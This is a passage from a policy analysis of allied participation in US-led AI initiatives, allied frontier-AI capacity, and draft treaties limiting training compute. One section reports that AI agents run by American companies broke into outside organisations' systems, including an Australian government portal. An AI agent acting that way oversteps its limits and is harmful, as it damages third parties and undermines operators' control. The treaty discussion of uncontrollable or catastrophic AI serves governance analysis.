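Governments' stated priorities also suggest that access to chips, training and investment helps explain who joins. The United Nations received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group of contributors to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A government that mainly wants such access has good reason to join an American grouping even if its voters dislike the president.

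Distrust of the United States can be a reason to join, because a government that expects Washington to restrict technology without warning may prefer to belong to the group that discusses the restrictions. Singapore's experience shows that joining gives little protection. It signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, the day before the United States released the data-centre rule that restricts chip shipments to Singapore. The declaration had not promised an exemption, so the United States broke no commitment, but any government that had joined in the hope of better treatment would have noticed that signing did not exempt Singapore.

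### Who stayed out

Of the absent countries, Canada best fits an explanation based on US standing. It is a neighbour and NATO ally with a strong AI research community and large mineral reserves, but it was not on the June list. The share of Canadians calling the United States reliable fell by 48 percentage points, the second-largest drop in the survey. Trump had also imposed tariffs on Canadian goods and repeatedly suggested that Canada should become an American state, which gave the Canadian government reasons to be cautious even without public anger. It isn't known whether Canada declined an invitation or never received one.

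Poland is evidence against a link between public trust in the United States and joining. It had not joined separately from the European Union, although its public is among the least hostile to the United States in Europe and 57 percent still call the country reliable. Germany and the Netherlands had both done so, with less trusting publics. The obvious difference is that German and Dutch companies make equipment that the chip industry cannot easily get elsewhere.

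Some EU members objected to the content of the San Francisco text. They feared that Washington's proposed rules were too broad and could limit Europe's control over its own technology policy and regulation, according to a Financial Times report summarised by iFeng. A government might have this worry about any powerful partner, but it is more pressing when that partner has recently threatened to take territory from an EU member, as Trump did with Greenland. This makes it hard to separate objections to the text from distrust of the United States.

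Several countries with low trust in the United States chose the Chinese-led organisation instead. It began in July with 29 founding members and quickly grew to 37, mostly developing countries. Members include Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, where 36, 34 and 19 percent of people respectively call the United States reliable, all below the median. But these three countries also trade heavily with China, want cheap technology and have no American alliance at stake, so they might well have joined even if opinion of the United States had been better.

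### Declarations that Washington refused to sign

Since 2023, US allies have shown little sign of reluctance to sign AI texts that the United States rejects, at least when those texts are non-binding. They should be more reluctant if American standing or leadership determined how governments act on AI.

| Text | American position | Signatories or supporters | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Sponsor | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 | Responsible military use, including testing and human accountability |
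| Paris summit, February 2025 | Refused | About 60, including international bodies | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| Military AI summit in Spain, February 2026 | Refused | 35 of the 85 countries present | Human responsibility for weapons, testing and oversight |
| India summit, February 2026 | Signed | Around 90, including international bodies | Wider access to AI, with voluntary measures on trust and safety |
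| Pax Silica joint statement, June 2026 | Sponsor | 35 | A pro-growth approach to AI |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Sponsor | 10 at first | Protecting AI supply chains |

The United States launched the 2023 declaration on military AI under President Biden, when majorities in most allied countries considered the US reliable. Most NATO members endorsed it, accepting principles such as testing military systems for their intended uses, training their operators, and keeping senior officials responsible for the most consequential applications. The declaration was not binding, and its principles were close to what many Western armed forces said they were already doing, so its wide support does not show how much Biden's better standing helped.

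At the Paris summit in February 2025, the Trump administration refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech there against excessive regulation. Britain was the only close ally that also refused to sign. Its government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security, and denied that it was following Washington.

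Five US allies (Australia, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands) signed the Paris statement, as did India and China, although the United States had rejected it. All five allies later joined Pax Silica, an American initiative based on a quite different view of AI. They evidently did not worry much about consistency, which again suggests that signing such statements has few consequences.

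The best sign that American standing affected participation comes from the military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. About 60 countries, including the United States, had backed the document from the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024. Only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña backed the document there, and the United States and China both refused. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe, and uncertainty about the future of that relationship, had made some governments hesitate to sign.

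Support fell at the A Coruña summit, but Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea all signed its text without the United States. The fall may have been due to the US decision not to sign, the content of the text, or both. The text was not legally binding, but it was more specific than its predecessors, and some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies.

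Later that month the United States signed the New Delhi AI summit's declaration, which had the widest support of all. It had not signed the Paris declaration, but its view of international rules was unchanged. Michael Kratsios, the White House's senior technology adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The American government could easily accept the declaration because it emphasised access, growth and voluntary cooperation. India also joined Pax Silica during the summit.

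The number of governments that signed these texts seems to depend more on what each text demands than on who sponsored it. Broad statements about access and growth attracted the most governments, while texts about weapons or protecting sensitive technology attracted fewer. The pattern isn't exact, and the organisers of Pax Silica invited far fewer countries than India did. But most close allies still signed when the US refused, and US sponsorship did not produce unusually wide support.

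### AI agents' break-ins and restrictions on American models

In 2026, AI agents run by American companies broke into the computer systems of outside organisations, including an Australian government portal. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions by itself, such as running programs or sending requests to other computers. After these break-ins, an ally that trusts the American government to keep its word may still doubt that the government can control its companies' technology, a concern that seldom arose in earlier alliances.

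Little evidence suggests that the break-ins changed which American agreements allies joined. One directly affected Australia, but the country remained in Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration the same year. Neither VOA nor The National mentions the break-ins in its account of the signing. Australia's new AI dialogue with China covers safety, but nothing published so far connects it to the break-in. China is one of Australia's largest trading partners, and the two governments had other reasons to talk.

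This is weak evidence that the incidents had no effect, because Pax Silica is about supply chains and leaving it would not have made Australian computers any safer. An affected government would be more likely to tighten its own security, question the company concerned, or change which AI systems its departments may buy. Washington and Beijing have discussed a way to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but allies have no comparable agreement with the United States that they could threaten to leave or insist on strengthening. Any change in their attitude may show only when someone asks them to sign a safety agreement.

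The American government's restrictions have drawn a clearer response. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made the AI company Anthropic disable access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to The National, Anthropic said the department was concerned that the models could be compromised and fall into the wrong hands. The order came in the same month as the summit where Washington promoted AI partnership. A State Department representative said that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American dominance in technology, and that the coalition was built on that understanding.

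Ten new partners joined Pax Silica that month anyway. But in December the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, told a meeting in Paris that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. She concluded that Europe should invest where the risks of dependence were greatest (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). She made the comparison less than six months after her organisation had joined an American technology partnership.

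The leaders of France, the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden, Finland and Croatia signed a pledge at the meeting to strengthen Europe's own AI industry, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. Four of the six countries are hedging, since they also belong to Pax Silica as individual members.

The Dutch government's cooperation also has limits. It belongs to Pax Silica but joins France in strongly opposing the MATCH Act, which would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing in China. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that Congress is adding the measure to its annual defence bill. Joining Pax Silica required almost no sacrifice from the Netherlands, but the MATCH Act threatens the sales of ASML, the country's most important technology company.

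## Can allies that distrust the United States build frontier AI without it?

The European leaders who pledged in December 2026 to strengthen their own AI industry will gain bargaining power only if that industry can replace some of what their countries now get from American companies. Under the rule for joining set out earlier, refusing is worth zero. Refusing is worth more to an ally with a good alternative, so the American offer has to be worth more than that alternative. In the invented example of a doubted leader and an obscure issue, joining was worth 1.5 to the ally. With an alternative worth 2, the same ally would refuse or ask for a side payment of more than 0.5.

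No ally seems to have an alternative to American frontier AI yet. A group of allies could probably train a capable model within a few years, but it would likely lag behind the best American models and would run on chips that American companies design.

### Where the compute is

The usual estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. About 75 percent of those systems' total performance was in the United States and 15 percent in China. Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares by May 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes the data. The 500 systems made up an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. Epoch AI also cautions that a machine's location does not show who uses it, because many customers rent compute from abroad.

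A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), uses customs records. It puts 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries combined, including the Gulf states. Customs records may miss smuggled chips, but most known smuggling is into China, so correcting for it would not raise the allies' share. The earlier estimate used a quite different method and gave nearly the same American share, so the figure is fairly solid.

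Allies control less AI compute than they host, because US companies own some of the data centres on their territory. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Allies also don't host much compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appeared to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves the AI company Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI cluster in operation.

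### What allies can offer or withhold

Allies control several things the United States needs to make and run AI chips. Besides Dutch and Japanese chip-making equipment, the most important is manufacturing in Taiwan. TSMC makes the advanced wafers for leading AI chips and packages the chips with their memory, according to Epoch AI. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of that memory.

Allies' energy is a growing asset because American data centres are running short of power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that the United States, its main allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone. Most of that electricity is already in use, but Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has wind, and Australia has room for solar farms. Allies also have capital, including Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which is twice the size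 of Saudi Arabia's.

Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. An allied project might try to recruit from this group, but the count doesn't show how many would join. It includes people who left home long ago and now work for American companies.

Allies would find it hard to threaten to withhold these assets. Taiwan and South Korea control some of the most important ones, but they rely on American protection, and their chipmakers' biggest customers are American. A Dutch or Japanese government that withheld equipment from American chip projects would also hurt its own exporters. Allies can more easily use these assets to ask for better terms.

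### The Oxford blueprint

In November 2025, 29 researchers and policy specialists proposed in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025, hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) that countries other than the United States and China develop frontier AI together. They call these countries "AI bridge powers". These countries have talent, data and computing facilities, but none is big enough to stay at the frontier alone.

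In their account, if such a country adopts American or Chinese models, a foreign state can cut off the service, copy sensitive data or withhold the best versions. If the country avoids those models, it may fall behind economically and militarily. Seven months later, the American order that cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models gave allies an example of such a cutoff.

The case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so members can share the cost. The cost of running the model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own users. The first two rows of the table give the blueprint's projections.

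| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Hardware for a leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |
| The same hardware, starting from the cost of Colossus | $7 billion | $13.3 billion | $25.3 billion | $48 billion |

The second row may be too low, because it starts from the cost of only the hardware that Elon Musk's company xAI used to train one model and multiplies it by 1.9 each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put the hardware cost of xAI's whole Colossus system, the world's leading one in March 2025, at $7 billion. The third row applies the same growth rate to that figure. At that rate, the hardware for one leading cluster would cost about twice as much by 2028 as the roughly €20 billion that the European Union has committed to its AI computing programmes.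 These figures also cover only a single run and a single cluster, while a frontier company may pay for several in a year.

Abecassis and colleagues propose concentrating staff and machines at a few core sites, letting members contribute money, compute, data or people, and sharing the rights to the resulting models. Instead of trying to match American spending, they would look for methods that need less scale and aim for reliability, which banks, hospitals and governments may value more than the highest test scores. They point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, whose models came close to the frontier on much smaller budgets.

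Followers do have a cost advantage. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, according to Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. At that rate, a project two years behind the leaders needs about an eighth of the compute they used. Being two years behind might be acceptable for a tax office but a serious handicap in cyber defence. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the gap could also widen if the leading models become able to do much of AI research.

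The plan's largest weakness is its assumption that members can keep buying advanced chips, many of them from American companies. Replacing those chips would require a separate and very expensive investment in semiconductors. Until then, even the allies most determined to escape American control would need American export licences, and the United States could slow the project by refusing them.

Members would also have to trust one another for many years. A joint project is itself an international agreement, which elections or budget cuts in any member country could disrupt. Abecassis and colleagues cite successful precedents such as the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus, but also the fusion reactor ITER, which is years late and far over its original budget.

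### European and national programmes

European governments have found it hard even to start building. The European Union plans up to five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. According to the blueprint, they were expected by 2027. The European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported that construction had not begun on any gigafactory. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Texas received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 of them by December.

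All five together would hold about half a million chips. Egan notes that the United Arab Emirates' 2025 agreement with Washington would let it import that many every year. Europe already has some machines running, notably the German supercomputer Jupiter with 24,000 chips, but they are small by frontier standards.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to bring a data centre into operation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a typical 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay would reduce the centre's lifetime value by $543 million, and doubling electricity prices would reduce it by $441 million. They estimate that a new American project takes about 24 months from approval to operation. Germany was the slowest of the ten countries, and a new data centre there can wait up to seven years for a grid connection. In the Netherlands,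 the wait can be up to ten years. The model relies on public data and many contestable assumptions, so its ranking of the factors that reduce a centre's value is more useful than its dollar figures.

Delay especially hurts anyone trying to catch up. The performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled about every nine months. If that continues, a cluster designed to match the world's best but opened three years later will have about a sixteenth of the performance of whichever cluster leads by then.

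Many national programmes aim to attract investment rather than achieve independence. India offers a twenty-year tax holiday to foreign data-centre operators. Britain promises faster grid connections in its AI Growth Zones, and France has announced €109 billion of investment commitments and cleared sites in advance. American companies can use such offers too. A data centre that Microsoft builds abroad gives the host country jobs, tax revenue and some power to regulate, but Microsoft still runs it.

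France has gone further than most allies in looking for other partners. It is pursuing a venture with the United Arab Emirates, worth more than $30 billion, to build an AI data centre. This would spread its dependence across more investors, though the data centre would probably still use American-designed chips.

### Chinese open models

The cheapest alternative is to download a Chinese model. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. If an ally runs a copy on its own machines, nobody else can switch it off. Abecassis and colleagues note that even American start-ups increasingly use Chinese open models, which suggests that companies in allied countries will find them attractive too.

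They estimate that, as of late 2025, open models trail the best closed ones by about three months in certain abilities and by more than six months in general. They also doubt that developers will keep publishing their best models. Once a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, the security services of the country that made it will probably press the company not to release it. An ally could keep the models it already had but would not get newer ones.

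Using a Chinese model also leaves an ally dependent on American hardware. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and China cannot meet its own demand for chips. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* reports that China offers its open technology mainly to developing countries. A defence ministry in Europe or Japan that relied on a Chinese company would replace one worry about foreign control with another. Open models are therefore a useful fallback for businesses, but they do little to help a government refuse an American security request.

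### Belfield's allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks most allies would rather work with the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a partnership in which the American government, its democratic allies and private companies would share the cost of training frontier models. They would commit in advance to buy the next generation of AI chips, build a cluster and train one model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would pay for a larger cluster, and licensed organisations in each member country would run the finished models.

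The United States would have more say than its allies. Belfield expects it to host the computers, guard them with its security services, and make the final decisions after consulting the others. He compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners help pay for the aircraft but the United States has first access to its advanced capabilities. Among private, national and allied projects, he ranks the allied one first for legitimacy, safety and three other qualities, second for security, and last for feasibility.

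Belfield argues that allies could get better terms if they had a believable AI project of their own. They could combine the Dutch and East Asian chip industries with British and Canadian researchers and energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Keeping those resources for themselves would slow an American project relative to China's, which gives Washington a reason to include them. Belfield calls this very much a second-best option. He also doubts that the allies would stay united, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan need American help against China, and neither Britain nor France is likely to provide that help instead.

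The history of the atomic bomb supports both parts of his argument. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share nuclear weapons information with it again. The British bomb was one reason for the agreement, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 was another. Britain's independence did not last long, because its submarines came to carry American missiles.

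### The compute coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want Washington to offer allies good terms before those allies build a rival. They propose a loose network of democracies, without a treaty or headquarters, that would host and supply the world's AI data centres together. They argue that this would serve American interests. The United States has limited grid capacity, and state legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centres. The Gulf states can build quickly, but Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain.

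Their requests to Washington include:

- avoiding tariffs on allies, abrupt diplomacy and sweeping rules that apply abroad
- giving allied investments in AI infrastructure a faster security review
- agreeing common rules on transparency and outside testing for AI developers
- sharing safety research and investing jointly in critical minerals
- giving coalition members preferential access to chips, on terms negotiated with them

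The last item is a revised version of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary from 2023 until the month it came out, so the proposal is partly a former official's view of how to improve the rule.

They call allies' worries about American reliability "understandable" but consider American technology and money indispensable. They also think hosting data centres would give allies some protection, because a country or bloc with even a few percent of the world's AI compute could do real harm by taking it offline. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* makes a similar case for Europe. But the threat works best if the host doesn't depend on the same data centres, since an ally whose own hospitals and banks used them would hesitate to shut them down.

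The proposal is least convincing on commitment. The next administration could reverse each of these concessions, and a network without a treaty gives allies little recourse. Data centres last longer than a presidential term, and an ally that changes its planning laws and builds power stations for the coalition cannot recover that investment if Washington later restricts its access to chips.

### What Washington offers

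American policy so far is mostly to sell AI to allies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance Leaves Allies* (Scott, 2025) reports that about two weeks after the plan's release, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told Asian ministers that "American AI is open for business". In February 2026 Kratsios announced an export programme that would provide finance, send technical volunteers abroad and fit partner countries' leading AI companies into American systems. These offers could save an ally a lot of money, but none of them gives it a say in how American companies train their most capable models or guarantees that its access will continue.

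Some advisers in Washington are more explicit about wanting to keep frontier development at home. Egan recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, such as Britain and Australia, and supplying other partners with "subfrontier" compute. Useful AI applications would reduce those partners' desire for frontier compute of their own. This is a think tank's advice, not government policy, but it would put those partners in the position that Abecassis and colleagues want their countries to avoid. Egan also warns that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains.

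So far, allies have complained mainly about losing access to American systems, and less about being excluded from developing them. The Atlantic Council reports European fears that the United States could use a "kill switch" on AI systems to force a diplomatic concession. It recommends that Washington accept a mix of American and allied technology instead of insisting on American products throughout.

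### Signing anyway or spending to escape

One prediction is that distrustful allies will sign American agreements anyway because they depend on the United States, just as Malaysia and Singapore quickly cooperated with the data-centre rule. The other is that distrust will lead them to spend heavily on alternatives, which will make them more likely to resist each later American request.

Officials in allied countries talk about relying less on the United States for AI, but the public funding planned or proposed is small beside American investment. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for tech sovereignty, told the European Parliament that the most important aim was "to build up European capacities when it comes to AI". Scott reports billions of euros in new EU funding and proposals in Japan and Australia to support local AI companies. The Atlantic Council expects governments worldwide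 to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure over five years, while America's biggest technology companies planned to spend about $670 billion in 2026 alone.

Procurement shows whether a government will do without American AI better than speeches do, because a ministry that buys a local product has to work with it even if it is worse. Several governments want to favour domestic suppliers over American ones, but in early 2026 the Atlantic Council judged that this was still "more a risk than a reality". The order against Anthropic's models came later and may have changed some decisions.

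It is also unclear how much of this spending comes from distrust. Governments want growth and jobs from AI, and many would subsidise it even if the American president were popular. Distrust and construction are also not closely linked. Trust in American reliability has collapsed in Germany, yet Germany has the longest timelines in the Carnegie model. Europe has even moved towards the American position in some ways, for instance by delaying parts of its AI Act.

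For the next few years, the first prediction looks stronger, at least for agreements that require little of allies. An ally can sign an agreement while also hedging, as the Netherlands and Germany are doing. Its alternatives will affect whether it signs only when they can replace something it would lose by refusing, as European turbine makers could in 1982.

China's experience suggests that allies would need a long time to build frontier AI without the United States. China has had a stronger motive than any ally to stop relying on American technology, and has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, but its leading AI chipmaker still produces only a small fraction of Nvidia's output. Allies would start with better equipment and factories than China has. But these belong to several countries with different fears, and the United States could offer any one of them a separate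 deal.

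## Would allies accept binding limits on frontier AI and compute?

No international agreement limits frontier AI or compute, so any answer is an inference from draft agreements, what each ally would lose, and earlier cases. The United States is not asking for such a limit. President Trump has said it opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Allies would face this choice if he changed his mind, or if his successor took a different view after January 2029.

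### A plan for the United States and China to lead

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the most detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with a commentary. It defines superintelligence as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The researchers think nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, and they want governments to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

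The draft limits training, the process that sets a model's internal parameters, by counting the arithmetic operations it uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
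| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned, with the same exceptions |

These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the maximum compute, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because training methods keep improving. If efficiency triples each year, the rate they cite, a training run at the limit in two years would match one nine times as large today.

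Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring chips. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to a declared site. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so owners of smaller clusters could do little. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 chips, would pass the maximum of 10²⁴ in about half a day if each of its chips matched an H100. Countries would also have to ban research aimed at more capable general models, since better methods could make up for fewer chips.

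An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Every proposal would need both countries' consent, and either could veto the technical staff's decisions. The council could add members or invite other countries to its discussions, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small because an agreement with fewer decision-makers is easier to adapt.

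Countries that joined could keep using their chips under supervision and buy more. Those that stayed out would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and might face sanctions. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members could take stronger action to disrupt the work.

Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state. Malaysia and Singapore responded quickly to the American data-centre rule, which gives this some support. But that rule already applied to their companies, and the draft treaty would also require the two countries to admit foreign inspectors and outlaw some research. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their plan does not exist and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

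### An agreement with an end date

An ally joining a treaty that might last for decades would have to trust a long series of American presidents. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) starts from a similar limit on training and examines how governments should relax or end it.

Finke judges possible conditions for raising the limit by four criteria, in order of importance: how accurately they track the danger, how much sovereignty they leave to governments, how easily everyone can verify them, and whether past treaties offer a good precedent. A fixed date is easy to verify but may arrive while AI is still dangerous. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments may not want to be bound by its decision.

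The recommended compromise is a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to raise the limit, taking account of AI systems beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Governments would still have to accept its conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government could also leave in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

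A short term reduces what an ally risks by joining an agreement. It also gives each new American president an easy way to end it, because refusing to extend an agreement breaks no promise. Any five-year term includes at least one presidential election.

Finke assumes that NATO members and China would sign. They do not include Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are essential to making advanced chips, although Finke expects the signatories to press other countries to join.

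Finke also assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Schmidt found only a modest loss of cooperation after a state left a treaty, which suggests that concern for reputation is a weak restraint. A government that thought it was close to a decisive military advantage would probably accept that loss.

### What the Netherlands, Japan and Britain would give up

Joining would burden countries differently, depending on what they make. The estimates below for three allies are inferences from the text Scher and colleagues drafted.

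The Netherlands would risk the most trade. Under the draft, AI chips could normally move freely between members, but each sale of equipment for making them would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. China could therefore block ASML from selling a machine to a factory in the United States or South Korea, and the United States could block a sale to China. The Dutch government currently decides on most licences for such sales itself. The council could also limit the number of AI chips made each year, which would reduce demand for ASML's machines.

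The definition of "equipment" would therefore matter a great deal to the Dutch. The same lithography machine can print processors for both phones and data centres. The draft would let members sell each other equipment for other advanced chips without restriction, but it leaves the list of equipment to a later annex. A narrow list might cost ASML little, while a broad one would subject much of its business to two foreign vetoes. Sales to Taiwan, which could not easily join as a state, would need a separate arrangement. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections, as it does with nuclear safeguards.

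The Netherlands would have strong bargaining power, however, because no other country makes machines as advanced as ASML's best. Scher and colleagues say the council could later admit states with particular leverage over AI. A Dutch government could reasonably demand a seat before agreeing to anything.

Japan would face the same controls on equipment made by Nikon and Tokyo Electron, and a more serious security problem. An American and a Chinese inspector would each have to approve any training run in Japan above 10²² operations. By a common rule of thumb, training a fairly small language model, with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion fragments of text takes about 4 × 10²² operations. China could therefore block an ordinary university or company project in Japan, which relies on the United States for protection against China.

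Japan has long accepted nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would probably accept AI inspections more readily from a similar body than from a rival government. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but these rely more on automated monitoring, which is less well developed.

Britain makes none of the machines that the chip industry depends on, so it would lose less trade. Its main asset is its researchers, many of them at London-based Google DeepMind. The treaty would outlaw some of their work, and inspectors might interview them to check that they had stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills for this research, so Britain's share of the burden could be large.

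Britain could also gain a role by supplying inspectors or helping to write the technical rules, since its government already has an institute that tests advanced AI. But the United States and China could run the agreement without British expertise more easily than without Dutch machines. Britain is therefore more likely than the Netherlands to end up bound by rules it had little part in writing.

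All three countries would have reason to object that the treaty preserved the advantage of those already ahead. American companies could keep selling access to models they had trained above the limit before it took effect, while an allied company that tried to train a comparable model would break the law. The treaty could therefore lock in the dependence that many European leaders want to reduce.

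### Public concern and distrust of Washington

Few voters seem to have noticed Pax Silica, but they would be much more likely to notice a binding limit. The Dutch and Japanese parliaments would have to approve a treaty that set one, and the British Parliament could delay it. Companies would campaign over lost sales, and local politicians would campaign over cancelled data centres. Chinese inspectors in a Japanese laboratory would make the news even if the government had negotiated quietly.

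In the rule for joining, salience makes it politically riskier to follow an unpopular leader, but it can help an agreement that voters want. Over Iraq, hostility to the United States and opposition to the war both turned voters against joining. With AI, voters could be hostile to the United States and still want the agreement. For example, a German who distrusts Washington and fears advanced AI may welcome a treaty that puts inspectors in American data centres.

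Opinion might therefore depend on which part of the agreement voters heard about most. The United States would have to visibly give something up before an ally's leader could tell voters that America had agreed to limit its own companies, which is easier to defend than an American request to limit the ally's. More incidents like the break-in at an Australian government portal could strengthen the case for limits but also reduce confidence in the country that has to enforce most of them.

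Finke finds it plausible that the American and British publics would support limits, but says the data for most other countries are sparse. Even people who support limits in general might not accept an American-led agreement, since Pew's 2025 survey found more trust in the European Union than in the United States to regulate AI.

A direct test would describe the same compute limit to every respondent but vary its sponsor, for example the United States, the European Union, or the United States and China together. It should also vary how much the limit would hurt the respondent's country, because people who support a limit in principle may change their minds if it closes a local factory. Myrick's experiment on polarisation used the same basic method.

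### Terms that could take the place of trust

A government that doubts Washington might still join if the agreement gave it less need for trust. Different terms address different doubts.

| Term | Doubt it mainly answers | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Allied inspectors in American data centres | Reliability: would the United States cheat in secret? | Domestic standing: would the next president leave openly? |
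| Votes for allies | Popularity: would joining look like obedience to Washington? | Domestic standing |
| Chips delivered in advance | Reliability: would promised benefits arrive? | Reliability of later supplies |
| Ratification and a domestic law | Domestic standing | Popularity |
| Slow, costly exit | Domestic standing | Reliability: would the United States comply while still a member? |

The draft's verification rules would give China more information about American data centres than they would give allies. Technical staff would share details of declared training runs with Washington and Beijing to support the two governments' own checks. Other members could request inspections, but the Executive Council would have to approve them by consensus, so the United States could apparently block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as a model,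 makes blocking much harder, because an inspection of a suspected site goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

Inspection would also be intrusive for some years. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access, because today's chips cannot securely report how their owners use them. They cite an estimate that developing better built-in monitoring for chips could take two to five years.

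Cooperation between governments' AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, could build some of the skill and trust needed. When an international network of these institutes was new, Thurnherr (2025) recommended in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that Britain and the United States freely share testing standards, software and definitions of AI incidents. They would decide case by case whether to share preliminary research, forecasts and test results for released models. They would normally withhold model weights, detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, and test results for unreleased models.

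Thurnherr is cautious because leaks could help rival states or criminals and make companies less willing to cooperate with the institutes. But an ally checking a limit on frontier AI would need some of the most restricted information, particularly about unreleased models. Existing proposals for cooperation would therefore provide much less information than verification requires. Thurnherr does suggest that the two institutes might share sensitive material with individual trusted allies, which would probably help Britain more than most other allies.

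A seat on the council would help an ally's leader argue that the country was not simply following Washington. It would also address the suspicion, familiar from CoCom, that the United States uses security rules to help its own companies. But shared decisions would be slower, and Scher and colleagues worry that dangerous new methods could appear suddenly. Their draft therefore lets the technical body's director change some limits for thirty days without waiting for the council. A council of twenty countries, each with a veto, would find it hard to make such changes permanent. Allies could instead share a few seats, or vote only on matters that affect their own industries.

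Finke mentions a more radical idea, in which members hold keys to one another's AI hardware and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This would give even a small ally leverage over a great power that broke the agreement. But the ally could also stop American AI development over an unrelated quarrel, so it is hard to imagine the Senate agreeing.

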